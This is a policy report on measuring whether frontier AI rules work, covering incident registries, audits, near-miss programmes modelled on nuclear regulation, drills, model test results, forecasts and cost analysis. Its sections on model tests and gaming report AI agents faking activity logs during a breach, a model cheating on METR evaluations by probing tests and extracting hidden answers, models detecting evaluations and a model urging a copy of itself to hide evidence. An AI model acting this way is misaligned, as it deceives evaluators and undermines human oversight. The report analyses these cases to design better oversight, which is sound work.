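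*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) is more relevant to frontier rules because it records failures of AI agents. Its largest block of records comes from one independent research site, and companies with mature disclosure programmes are more visible in it. It contains few records of safeguards that worked, and it counts a malware campaign as one record however many victims there are. The paper therefore warns that none of its counts estimates how common incidents are, how risky a vendor is or how well a control works. A review body that used the registry to rank rules would be going against that warning.

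Combining databases does not remove these biases. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, builds an index from several series and compares it with the growth in AI use, but it reports problems with every series. In the AI Incident Database, public attention brings in more reports as AI use grows, which can create a false link between the two. Newspapers may also stop covering individual failures as AI becomes routine, and according to the paper, this under-reporting probably far outweighs the effect of extra attention. The misuse figures that OpenAI and Anthropic publish depend on how much each company invests in detection, so a company that hires more investigators will appear to have more misuse.

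These collections are still useful for finding kinds of failure that a rule does not cover, but they are poor evidence that one rule produced fewer failures than another.

### What audits and fixed definitions can repair

An audit of reporting estimates how many incidents are missing from the record. Epidemiologists count hidden cases of a disease by comparing two independent lists, and a review body could do the same. Suppose a developer reports 5 incidents. Auditors search its logs without seeing the reports and find 12, of which 3 are among the 5. The auditors therefore found three-fifths of the reported incidents. If they were equally good at finding the others, their 12 are three-fifths of the total, which must be about 20:

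estimated total = 5 × 12 ÷ 3 = 20

When the numbers are small, one shared incident more or less changes the estimate a lot. If the two lists shared two incidents instead of three, the estimate would be 30, and if they shared four it would be 15. The method also assumes that an incident missing from one list is no harder to find on the other, which is doubtful in AI. The agents in the Hugging Face breach faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local, and the developer and the auditor may both miss an incident that leaves no accurate record. The true total would then be higher than the estimate.

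Reports from employees could provide another list. From January 2027, California's Attorney General must publish a yearly summary of whistleblower reports, but this too will be anonymised and aggregated, so the review body would need the original reports to match them with incidents.

The body also needs its own definition of a serious incident, which it would apply to every developer regardless of local law. It should record the facts of each case as well as its classification, so that staff can reclassify old cases when the definition changes. When a legislature widens its definition, the body should count incidents under both the old and new versions for at least a year. Analysts could then separate the increase caused by the new wording from any change in safety.

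These repairs depend on developers handing over enough detail. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer is Scott Singer, supports the approach behind SB 53 but concludes that California still has to make sure that government receives sufficient information about serious incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) adds that collecting reports does not reduce risk by itself, since someone has to analyse the causes. One well-investigated incident can show which safeguard failed and whether a proposed rule would have required a better one, even though it provides almost no information about how often such incidents occur.

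Even with audits and fixed definitions, serious incidents are too rare for counts to show reliably which rule is better. Suppose a perfect audit recovered the true totals in the earlier example, 20 incidents under the worse rule and 10 under the better one. Two equally good rules with equal exposure would still produce a gap at least that large by chance about one time in ten.

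## Substitute measures and how to test them

Serious incidents are too rare for a review body to use them to rank most rules within a useful time, so it will have to rely on substitute measures, which it can observe more often or sooner than the harm itself. Candidates include near misses, how quickly developers catch and stop failures, model test results and expert forecasts. Any of these can improve while the harm gets worse, so the body needs to test a substitute before using it to judge a rule.

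### What makes a substitute valid

For a substitute measure to be valid, developers who score better on it must have fewer serious incidents, and a rule's effect on the measure must predict the rule's effect on the harm.

Reviewers can easily check that a substitute measure correlates with harm but forget to check whether changing the measure would change the harm. For example, developers with long safety frameworks might have fewer incidents because careful companies tend to write more. Framework length would then correlate with harm, but a law requiring longer frameworks might not prevent any.

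The statistician Ross Prentice set out a strict version of the test for medical trials in 1989. As *Informed decision‐making*, a review of statistical methods for evaluating substitutes, explains, a trial that looks for an effect on the substitute must also be a valid test for an effect on the true outcome. This requires the substitute to capture the treatment's whole effect. Applied to AI rules and simplified, the criterion is:

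P(harm | substitute, rule) = P(harm | substitute)

Once the reviewer knows a developer's score on the substitute measure, knowing which rule applied to the developer gives no further information about the chance of harm.

Suppose 2 percent of the faults developers catch within a day turn into serious incidents, compared with 10 percent of those they catch later. Under the old rule, developers catch 40 percent of faults within a day, so 6.8 percent of all faults become serious. A new rule raises that share to 80 percent. If the 2 and 10 percent figures hold under both rules, the proportion of faults that become serious falls to 3.6 percent, and detection time was a good substitute measure. But developers might meet the new rule by telling staff to close alerts quickly without investigating, so that 7 percent of the faults they catch within a day still become serious. The total would then rise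 to 7.6 percent, even though developers caught twice as many faults within a day.

Few measures can pass Prentice's test in practice. The reporting guideline *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* calls his criteria "conceptually important but of limited usefulness in practice". *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* gives one reason: a single trial rarely has the statistical power to show that a substitute captures a treatment's full effect. Medical researchers therefore pool data from many trials and check whether the treatments that improved the substitute most also helped patients most. Buyse (2011), in *Statistical validation of surrogate outcome measures*, suggests that Prentice's definition may have made people too pessimistic about whether any measure could qualify.

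A review body would have no stock of AI trials to pool, but it could run some cheaper checks:

- It could compare the substitute with less serious harms, such as small data leaks, which are common enough to count.
- It could go through past incidents and ask whether a better score would have stopped them.
- It could list the ways a rule might change the harm without changing the substitute. A shorter reporting deadline, for example, might take engineers away from repairs.

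A measure that passes all of these checks is still unproven. One that clearly fails any of them should not decide between two rules.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s doctors commonly prescribed drugs to suppress the extra beats, reasonably assuming that this would reduce deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested that assumption by giving some patients a drug and others a placebo.

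For two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, the trial enrolled 1,498 patients with at least six extra heartbeats an hour, according to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a review of the evidence on flecainide. The researchers assigned patients to a drug or placebo only after confirming that a drug could suppress their extra beats, so the drug improved the substitute measure in every patient who received it.

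The researchers stopped this part of the trial early because too many patients on the drugs were dying. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reported that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on a drug (8.3 percent) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5 percent).

| Cause of death | On a drug (755 patients) | On placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbed heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
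| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

The extra beats met the first condition, since patients who had more of them were in more danger. They failed the second because the drugs also harmed the heart in some way the investigators could not identify, and that harm outweighed any benefit. A reviewer who required substitutes to have a plausible mechanism would have accepted this one.

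Non-fatal problems gave no warning either, because fainting, dangerous but survivable rhythms and the need for a pacemaker were about equally common in both groups. The researchers discovered the harm because they had a comparison group and counted deaths. A review body should likewise keep recording serious incidents while it relies on substitute measures.

People can also apply such a finding too widely. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors extended the trial's result to patients with quite different heart conditions, whom the trial had not studied. Similarly, a substitute that fails for one AI rule may still work for another. Detection time could be misleading for a rule that rewards closing alerts but a good measure for one that requires better monitoring software.

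### Near misses and the nuclear precursor programme

A simple count of near misses gives the same weight to an agent that sends one forbidden web request and an agent that almost shuts down a hospital. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) avoids this problem in its Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which estimates how likely each event at a nuclear plant was to end in damage to the reactor core, the outcome the industry is trying to prevent.

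The NRC set up the programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the programme's main purpose was to evaluate risk across all operating plants rather than grade individual ones. That suits a body that reviews rules, which is also concerned with the whole industry.

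According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), analysts calculate one of two probabilities. If something disrupted the plant, such as a loss of outside power, they estimate the chance of core damage given that disruption. If equipment was broken but nothing disrupted the plant, they estimate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. A backup generator that was unable to start for three months therefore counts as a near miss even if nobody needed it in that time.

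| Estimated probability of core damage | NRC's term | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Not a precursor | The event drops out |
| At least 1 in 1,000,000 | Precursor | The NRC includes it in its yearly trends |
| At least 1 in 10,000 | Important precursor | The NRC also tracks these as a separate group |
| At least 1 in 1,000 | Significant precursor | The NRC reports it to Congress |

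For disruptions, the lowest threshold can be higher at some plants, which keeps routine shutdowns off the list.

The process begins with the event reports that plants must file by law. A contractor screens out about 85 percent of them. NRC analysts study the rest by adjusting a computer model of the plant to match what happened. They treat whatever failed as certain to fail, and give the safeguards that worked their ordinary chance of failing. A second analyst checks the result, and the plant's operator has 30 days to comment on any event that counts as a precursor. In 2024 plants filed 165 reports, of which 24 needed analysis, according to Hunter (2025), in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*. There were ten precursors that year, including one found through an inspection rather than a report.

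On 10 August 2020 a windstorm damaged all six sources of outside power at the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa. The reactor shut down automatically, and two diesel generators powered the safety systems. Debris clogged a strainer in the cooling-water supply to one generator, so operators bypassed the strainer. Outside power returned to the safety systems about 25 hours after the plant lost it, and the core was not damaged.

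The NRC's *Loss of Offsite Power caused by High Winds during Derecho* (2021) put the probability of core damage at 8 × 10⁻⁴, or one in 1,250. The most likely path to core damage accounted for about 35 percent of that probability. On this path, both generators and then two systems for pumping water into the reactor would have failed, and operators would not have restored power within 30 minutes.

The analysis also shows how a near miss can be used to measure a rule's value. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, the NRC required American plants to prepare for a long loss of power, and they bought portable pumps and generators, known as FLEX equipment. The analysts found that the probability would have been about ten times higher without this equipment. Nobody needed it that day, so a count of accidents would not have shown any benefit from the requirement.

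A compliance audit would also have missed the danger. Inspectors found no violations that were more than minor, but the NRC's *Public Meeting on Risk Insights Associated with DAEC Derecho* notes that the event ranked high in risk even though the emergency systems kept working. A company can obey every rule and still come close to disaster, which may mean the rules have a gap.

However, the estimate depends on judgement. The NRC had no settled data on how reliable portable equipment is. An early review suggested that portable generators failed to start three to ten times as often as permanent ones, and the analysts chose a factor of three. They also dropped an assumption that the plant needed to restore normal power within 72 hours. They identified both choices as key uncertainties in the result.

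Hunter's figures for 2015 to 2024 show why the weighting matters. The NRC recorded 74 precursors in that decade, but two, including Duane Arnold, accounted for about 65 percent of the total risk. A rule that prevented half of the other 72 but neither of those two would have cut the count by almost half and the total risk by less than a fifth.

Hunter also found no significant upward trend and took this as a sign that oversight remains effective. That inference is too strong, because we cannot tell from a flat trend what would have happened under weaker oversight. The with-and-without calculation for FLEX is better evidence that a particular requirement helps.

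### What an AI version would need

An AI precursor programme would need a list of events that developers must report even when nobody is hurt. Some would be disruptions, such as an agent reaching the internet without permission. Others would be weaknesses that nothing had yet exploited, such as a monitoring tool that stopped recording for two weeks.

It would also need a defined end point. The NRC estimates the chance of one outcome, core damage, but frontier AI could cause several kinds of disaster. The body would need a separate calculation for each, such as a destructive cyberattack, the theft of a model's weights or help with a biological weapon, because an event could come close to one without coming close to the others.

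The hardest part would be estimating how often each safeguard fails. Suppose an agent escapes its test environment but staff stop it before it reaches another company. Analysts might judge that monitoring software misses such an agent 20 percent of the time, that staff then fail to notice it by other means 30 percent of the time, and that the target's own defences fail 10 percent of the time:

0.2 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.006, or 0.6 percent

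Multiplying these probabilities is valid only if the 30 and 10 percent figures stay the same however the earlier safeguards failed. An agent, unlike a storm, can break that assumption by looking for a route around several safeguards at once. If in one case in ten the agent would fake its logs well enough to fool both the software and the staff, the probability rises to about 1.5 percent. Planted tests could help estimate these figures, but a new model might be better at avoiding detection than the one tested.

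Developers also change their models and safeguards much more often than nuclear plants change their pumps. The body would therefore need a description of each developer's safeguards as they were on the date of the event. In the first years, it should probably sort near misses into probability bands, each covering a factor of ten, and have two teams rate each event separately. The ranking of events will be more trustworthy than the probabilities.

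When the NRC moved its programme to its research office in the late 1990s, the commissioners stressed that the assessment of operating events should remain independent of licensing. A review body would already be separate from licensing.

### Time to detect, time to stop and repairs

Measures of safeguard performance record how a developer handles failures. Time to detect is measured from the start of a failure until somebody recognises it, and time to stop from then until the failure can do no more damage. The share of audit findings fixed shows whether a developer repairs the weaknesses that outsiders identify.

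Faster detection can clearly reduce harm when a failure builds up over days. The agents broke into Hugging Face over three days, so a developer that noticed on the first day could have limited the breach. Faster detection matters much less when the harm takes minutes. For example, a developer that detects the theft of a model's weights an hour later cannot get the copy back.

Each time measure needs a precise start and end. In the Hugging Face case, the break-in began on 11 July and OpenAI noticed suspicious activity eight days later, on 19 July. But 40 days passed between the first sighting of an agent on the internet in May and the shutdown of the service the agents had taken over. OpenAI resumed testing two days after that shutdown and the break-in followed, so a body could count a failure as stopped only if it does not return within, for example, 30 days.

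Average detection times also leave out failures that nobody detects. Suppose the body arranges ten harmless drills at each of two developers, and both detect five of them after one hour. Developer A misses the other five, while Developer B detects them after three days. A's average detection time is one hour and B's is 36.5 hours, so A looks far better although it missed half the drills. The body should instead report the share of all drills that each developer detected within an hour, a day and a week.

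In a drill, the organisers also know when the failure began, and they can run as many drills as they need without waiting for a real failure. If developers do not know the dates, they cannot put their best staff on duty for a drill. The main weakness is that a drill may be easier to spot than a capable agent that is trying to hide.

The share of audit findings that a developer has fixed is a less reliable measure. A developer that repairs 18 minor weaknesses and leaves two dangerous ones open has fixed 90 percent. It can also raise its score by hiring an auditor who finds only easy problems. The body should report serious findings separately and have another team retest a random sample of the repairs.

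Even a real repair may stop working when the developer changes its model or the surrounding software. Brundage and colleagues recommend that every audit finding list the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds. If a review body followed this advice, a developer would have to confirm after a major update that earlier repairs still worked before the body would count them again.

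### Model test results

Developers and outside evaluators test every major model, so test results are plentiful. But the results can depend heavily on how the evaluator scores the tests, as METR (2026) showed in its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of the tasks it completes with a 50% success rate. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to do it. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of the software tasks. In one case it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests that would decide its score. In another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR had to decide how to treat these attempts.

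| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | — |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, although all three are based on the same work by the same model. METR considers none of the figures a robust measurement. The choice of figure also affects how models rank. The first puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, while the last would put it far ahead of Opus. Part of the difficulty is a shortage of long tasks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of METR's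 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more.

Suppose a training rule cut a model's time horizon on hacking tasks by a fifth. If one evaluator counted cheating as failure and another counted it as success, the difference in scoring would hide the rule's effect. Even with consistent scoring, an estimate that ranges from 5 to 40 hours is too imprecise to reveal a change of that size. The body should therefore choose the scoring method before the test, use it for every model, and also publish the results under the main alternatives. If a rule appears to work under only one scoring method, the test has not shown that it works.

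A time horizon is also an odd measure of a safety rule's success, because it measures ability, and a rule could make a model much safer without making it any less able. For a rule that aims to reduce forbidden behaviour, the share of tasks on which the model cheats may be more useful. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. But METR believes the wording of prompts and tasks can also affect the cheating rate, so the wording would have to stay the same in any comparison.

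The terms of the evaluation matter too. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR says their review did not change its conclusions, but that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A review body that uses test results needs its own right to publish them.

An AI model that recognises a test may behave differently afterwards, as a person might after being watched by an examiner. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the test environment. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) argues that recent models detect evaluations and adjust to them, and that full access to a model's weights and training logs would not solve the problem. Rost presents the paper's wider patterns as hypotheses because they come from one analyst's ratings of six governance arrangements.

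A substitute measure would lose its link to the harm if a rule led developers to produce models that behaved better only when they recognised a test. Scores would improve, but the danger would stay the same. The review body could check for this by disguising some tests as ordinary work and comparing the results with records of real use. If a model broke its limits in 1 percent of obvious tests and 5 percent of disguised ones, the second figure would be the better guide to its behaviour in real use.

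Tests also become less useful over time. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that benchmarks saturate, meaning that models score so close to the maximum that the results no longer show which model is better. A review body that used a saturated safety test to compare rules would give every rule the same score.

### Forecasts conditional on a rule

Experts can estimate the effects of a rule before anybody has tried it. The body would ask each of them for two probabilities, such as the chance of a serious incident in 2028 if developers have three days to report and the chance if they have fifteen. The difference is the expert's estimate of what the shorter deadline would achieve. Forecasts of when AI will reach a certain ability cannot be used to estimate a rule's effects unless the forecasters specify which rules apply.

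Questions to experts have to separate a rule's effect from the circumstances in which a legislature would adopt it. Congress is more likely to pass a strict deadline after a disaster. An expert asked what will happen "if Congress passes a three-day deadline" may predict more incidents because passage would suggest that AI had become more dangerous. It is better to ask the expert to imagine that a coin toss decides between the two deadlines on a fixed date, with everything else the same.

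Reviewers can judge forecasters by their calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if events that they give a 20 percent chance happen about 20 percent of the time. Calibration alone is not enough, since somebody who gives the long-run average for every question can be well calibrated and tell a rule-maker nothing new. The Brier score also rewards forecasts that separate likely events from unlikely ones. It is the average squared gap between the forecast and the result, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not:

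Brier score = average of (forecast − result)²

A forecast of 70 percent scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, so lower is better. The body could give more weight to people with low scores, but it would need a long record to do so fairly. Someone whose 80 percent forecasts are perfectly calibrated should be right about 16 times in 20, but luck could easily make it 13 or 19. After 20 questions, it would be hard to tell this person from someone whose true rate was 70 percent. The weights should therefore start equal and change slowly.

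Forecasts about rules are also hard to check because only one of the two conditions comes true, so nobody can test the other forecast. The body could partly solve this by asking about results that will arrive soon, such as how long developers take to report incidents in New York in the first half of 2027. It could also ask experts to predict the outcome of a randomised audit trial, which would directly test their judgement of a rule's effect.

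Good predictions of reporting times do not prove that a forecaster can estimate the risk of a catastrophe. For events with a 1 percent chance, the body would need hundreds of resolved forecasts to tell a good forecaster from a bad one. Experts may also share a mistake, especially if they read the same papers or work for the same few organisations. The body should publish the average forecast, the spread and the forecasters' reasons. It should not describe an expert's estimate as evidence that a rule has worked, because the estimate contains no new observations of the rule's effects.

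### How measures degrade and how to protect them

Once companies know that a number will affect how officials treat them, they try to improve the number itself. Economists call this Goodhart's law, and the false pollution readings in Gujarat are one example. A review body would not punish anyone, but developers would still have a reason to improve their scores if a rule-maker might tighten or relax a rule based on those scores.

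METR's report contains an example of a measure that pressure could ruin. GPT-5.6 Sol showed obvious bad behaviour, including cheating and concealing what it had done wrong, and METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and shared this. One practice METR credits is that OpenAI did not train the model to change its chain of thought, the text a model writes while working through a problem. If officials ranked developers by how often that text revealed bad intentions, the easiest way to improve would be to train the model not to write them down. The score would improve, but monitors would lose one of their best sources of warning.

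METR says that it could become more worried if future models show much less bad behaviour, because they may have learned to hide it. The OpenAI incidents it reviewed included attempts by the model to tell another copy of itself to conceal evidence. Unannounced tests and records of real use are the best way to check whether a model is behaving better or just hiding bad behaviour better.

The body should pair each measure with another that would get worse if a developer gamed the first. For example, it could report how long developers take to close alerts alongside the share of closed alerts that staff later have to reopen. It could also compare the number of near misses a developer reports with the number that auditors find in its logs.

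Using more measures also makes a chance finding more likely. If a review body tests a rule that has no effect on ten independent measures at the usual 5 percent level, it has a 40 percent chance of finding a significant effect on at least one. In its 2024 report, the NRC tested nine overlapping groups of precursors for trends and found one trend, a decline at boiling-water reactors that only just met the standard for significance. The body should name its main measure in advance and use the rest as checks.

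**Unannounced measures.** The body does not need to tell developers exactly how it will check the law's effects, though they have a right to know what the law requires. It could publish a list of possible measures and draw a few by lot each year. A court or national archive could hold a sealed record of the draw, so that nobody could accuse the body of choosing its measures after seeing the results. Brundage and colleagues similarly want auditors to protect their criteria against gaming.

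Comparing results from announced and unannounced drills helps show how much preparation affects detection. If developers detect 90 percent of announced drills and 55 percent of unannounced ones, preparation probably explains much of the difference. A rule that raised only the detection rate for announced drills would have led companies to prepare for drills without improving their detection of unannounced ones.

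Every measure should have a retirement date from the start, perhaps three years away. The review body should retire a measure sooner if nearly every developer reaches the top score, if the gap between results from announced and unannounced tests grows, or if test questions leak into training data. It should run the old and new measures together for a year to connect the two series, because otherwise a change of measure could be mistaken for a change in safety.

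The table rates the main substitutes. The ratings are judgements, and they assume that the body has legal access to developers' records.

| Measure | How often it gives data | Link to serious harm | Ease of gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near misses, weighted by the probability of disaster | Fairly often, if the law requires reports of harmless events | Strong in principle, but depends on uncertain estimates of how safeguards fail | Moderate, because developers can leave events unreported |
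| Time to detect and stop failures | As often as the body runs drills | Strong for harms that build up over days, weak for those that take minutes | Low in unannounced drills, high in figures that developers supply |
| Share of audit findings fixed | After every audit | Moderate for serious findings, weak for minor ones | High unless a second team retests the repairs |
| Model test results | At every major release | Uncertain, and weaker if models recognise tests | High, because developers can train for the test and models can cheat |
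| Forecasts conditional on a rule | Whenever the body asks | Indirect, and hard to check for rare harms | Low for developers if the experts have no stake in the rule |

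## From evidence to a recommendation

Suppose a review body has replayed several incidents, run drills and collected forecasts, and most of this evidence mildly favours a stricter rule. Before recommending the rule, the body needs to know what burdens it would impose and how much extra safety would justify them.

### What a rule costs

In September 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, proposed requiring quarterly reports from companies developing very powerful AI models. The reports would have covered current and planned training, the protection of model weights and the results of safety tests (Federal Register, 2024). BIS estimated that they would take up to 15 companies a total of 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours each. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal in January 2025, but the dispute over BIS's estimate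 still shows the problems a review body would face.

Industry thought the official estimate of 333 hours was far too low. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) reports that three trade groups objected to it and that the chief executive of a payments company estimated the burden at $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company. At $100.61 an hour, the rate a California study used for lawyers, 333 hours would cost about $34,000, so her lowest estimate is 17 times as high. One of the trade groups, CCIA (2024), asked BIS to require reports once or twice a year and to allow 60 days for follow-up questions. An objection like CCIA's is especially useful to a review body because it offers a cheaper rule to compare with the proposed one.

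Rinehart asked three chatbots to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours. Their estimates for the first year ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours. He suggests that officials systematically underestimate such costs, but one of the three estimates was below the official figure, and none was based on observing anyone do the work. Official estimates have a poor record, though the errors go both ways. Rinehart cites a 2018 review in which Congress's audit office examined 200 paperwork estimates. One was too low by as much as $270 million, and another was too high by more than 12 million hours.

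A review body with access to developers' records could measure how many hours staff work to comply with a rule after it takes effect. It could then publish that figure alongside the agency's and the developers' forecasts. Once it had done this for a few rules, legislators would know whose forecasts to discount.

The body should count only the cost that a rule adds. A developer that already reports within 72 hours in New York would spend almost nothing more to meet the same deadline in California. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) similarly argues that many documentation duties may be trivial for developers who already planned to do the work.

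Delaying a model's release can cost far more than the paperwork a rule requires. Suppose a rule requires a four-week audit before release, and each year's new models are worth $26 billion a year more to users than the ones they replace. The audit would then cost users $2 billion. The developers' lost revenue would be a poor measure of this cost, since some customers would buy from a competitor and others would keep using the old model. If the new model is good at finding security flaws, the delay would also have a benefit, because hospitals and banks would get four more weeks to repair their software before criminals could use the model.

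Rules with high compute thresholds spare most small companies. *SB 53 FAQs*, which describes an earlier version of California's bill, estimates that a training run at the bill's threshold costs tens of millions of dollars, at the high end of that range, which is too much for an early-stage startup. The burden is heaviest for companies that can afford such a run but have little revenue. Compliance costs of $815,500 are 0.16 percent of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million a year, but 4 percent for one that earns $20 million. The body should therefore report costs by company size, because a modest total can hide a heavy burden on one or two companies.

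Governments also pay to read the reports and enforce the rules. In an analysis of SB 53, the California Legislature described the cost of enforcing the bill's whistleblower provisions as unknown but potentially significant.

### Break-even analysis

It is very hard to estimate how far a rule lowers the chance of a catastrophe. Break-even analysis asks an easier question, which is how large the reduction would have to be for the rule to be worth its cost. The rule pays if:

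cut in annual probability × loss > annual cost

The four-week audit costs $2 billion a year. If the disaster it should prevent would cost $1 trillion, the smallest cut that justifies the audit is:

$2 billion ÷ $1 trillion = 0.002, or 0.2 percentage points

A fall from 1 percent a year to 0.8 percent would just cover the audit's cost. If the probability started at 0.1 percent, even a rule that eliminated the danger would cost more than it saved. The size of the loss matters just as much. For a disaster costing $100 billion, the audit would have to cut the annual probability by 2 percentage points to break even.

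Counting disasters could never confirm a cut this small. By the rule of three, showing that the annual probability was below 0.2 percent would take 1,500 years without a disaster. The body therefore has to judge from near misses, replays and forecasts whether the cut is plausible. The audit is worth having if even the most sceptical credible estimate is a cut of 0.5 percentage points, and not worth having if even the most optimistic is 0.05. When credible estimates fall on both sides of 0.2, the analysis doesn't settle the question, but the body can see that it needs a better estimate of the cut.

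Developers' documents will rarely supply the starting probability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that frontier safety frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical risk thresholds that aviation and nuclear power use. The body would have to estimate the probability itself, and should publish the estimate as a range.

A cheap rule can break even with a much smaller reduction in risk. If a reporting duty cost each of six developers $815,500 a year, the total would be about $5 million. Against a loss of $1 trillion, the duty would only have to cut the annual probability by one in 200,000. This makes break-even analysis easy to abuse, because almost any reporting duty looks worthwhile if the imagined disaster is big enough. A report prevents nothing if nobody reads it, so the body should explain, step by step, how the rule could stop the disaster, including who would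 receive the information and what they could do with it.

### Expected loss and regret

A body that compares two rules also has to consider how each would perform if AI turned out to be more dangerous than expected. In the invented example below, a light rule costs $1 billion a year and a strict one costs $5 billion. In the mild scenario, safeguards work well and AI causes no serious harm under either rule. In the severe scenario, AI incidents cause an average of $30 billion in harm a year under the light rule. The strict rule prevents four-fifths of that, leaving $6 billion. The table adds each rule's cost to the remaining harm.

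| Rule | Loss in the mild scenario (90% likely) | Loss in the severe scenario (10% likely) | Expected loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | $1 billion | $31 billion | $4.0 billion | $20 billion |
| Strict | $5 billion | $11 billion | $5.6 billion | $4 billion |

Expected loss is the sum of the possible losses, each weighted by its probability. For the light rule, that is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 31 = 4.0. By this measure, the light rule is the best choice.

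Regret is the gap between a rule's loss and the loss under the best rule for the same scenario. If the severe scenario comes true, a country with the light rule loses $31 billion when it could have lost $11 billion, a regret of $20 billion. A country with the strict rule has no regret in the severe scenario and a regret of $4 billion in the mild one. Minimising the maximum regret therefore means choosing the strict rule.

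The two methods disagree because the regret method ignores probability. Expected loss would also favour the strict rule if the chance of the severe scenario were above one in six, or about 17 percent. The body should publish that switching point alongside its own estimate of 10 percent, so that legislators who put the chance at 5 percent or 30 percent can see which rule follows from their view.

Expected loss is only as reliable as the 10 percent figure, which may be little better than a guess. Regret needs no probabilities, but it depends heavily on which scenarios the body includes. Suppose a developer persuades the body to add a third scenario, in which strict audits hold back a medical breakthrough. Losses in that scenario are $30 billion under the strict rule and $1 billion under the light one. The strict rule's largest regret rises to $29 billion, and the method now favours the light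 rule, however unlikely the new scenario is. The body should settle the list of scenarios before calculating anything, and say who proposed each one.

### What elected rule-makers should decide

Experts can improve some of the numbers in these calculations, such as the cost of an audit, but others, such as the dollar value of a life, are value judgements that research cannot settle. Suppose the $1 trillion loss includes 50,000 deaths, which the body counts at $10 million each. If a legislature preferred $5 million, the loss would fall to $750 billion and the four-week audit would have to cut the annual probability by 0.27 percentage points instead of 0.2.

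The choice between expected loss and regret is also political, because it determines how much the public gives up to avoid an unlikely disaster. The weight given to harm to future generations, or to the survival of small developers, is political too. Elected rule-makers should set these values in the body's mandate. If they can't agree, the body should show the result under each of the main options.

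The probability of the severe scenario is different because it concerns what will happen rather than what people want. A minister who dislikes audits might be tempted to cut it from 10 percent to 2 percent, but the duty to respond would require the minister to defend that change in public.

### Confidence grades, dissent and a fixed plan

A recommendation should come with a grade for the evidence behind it. Medicine has a system for this called GRADE, with four levels. Reviewers start randomised trials at "high" and observational studies at "low". They lower the grade for problems such as bias, inconsistent results or evidence from a different population, and can raise it for reasons such as a very large effect. The table shows one way a body could adapt the levels to AI rules.

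| Grade | Typical evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High | Several randomised trials at frontier developers, with similar results | None so far |
| Moderate | One sound trial at frontier developers | A possible result if Illinois assigned audits by lottery |
| Low | A strong trial in another industry | Assigning auditors at random and paying them from a common fund, as in Gujarat |
| Very low | A single replay, text scores or forecasts alone | A shorter reporting deadline, judged by the Hugging Face breach |

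The grade describes the evidence, not how strongly the body recommends the rule. The body could firmly recommend a cheap, reversible rule on low-grade evidence and hesitate over an expensive one backed by moderate evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the effectiveness of safety frameworks uncertain because most are recent, public information is scarce and there are no standardised external audits. A review body should go further and grade the evidence for each duty in the frameworks, and name the study that would raise the grade.

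Members who dissent should publish their reasons, including the number or judgement they dispute. Suppose seven of nine members put the chance of the severe scenario at 10 percent and two put it at 25 percent. At 25 percent, the expected loss is $8.5 billion under the light rule and $6.5 billion under the strict one, so the two dissenters would recommend the strict rule. The two sides disagree about one probability, and a legislator can ask each to defend its estimate. If a dissent only calls for more research, lobbyists can quote it, but the rule-maker learns very little from it.

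The body should also report where its members agree. Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy*, a summary of a *Science* article by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, suggests that policymakers help experts reach consensus, including on what remains uncertain. If members voted nine to nothing on the cost of audits and seven to two on the danger, a legislature would know that the danger was more disputed and could spend its time accordingly.

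Before it sees any results, the body should publish what results would lead it to make each recommendation. For example, it might promise to recommend random assignment of auditors if this cuts the number of missed serious problems by at least a quarter and adds less than 10 percent to the cost of an audit. Without such a promise, members could accept weaker evidence for a rule they liked.

The plan should also specify when the body will analyze the data. If the body tests a rule that has no effect once a year for five years as data build up, and announces success the first time the result is significant at the 5 percent level, its chance of a false success is about 14 percent. A stricter cutoff for the early analyses solves this. The body can change its plan for a good reason, but it should date the change and report the result it would have reached under the original plan.

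### How much evidence to demand

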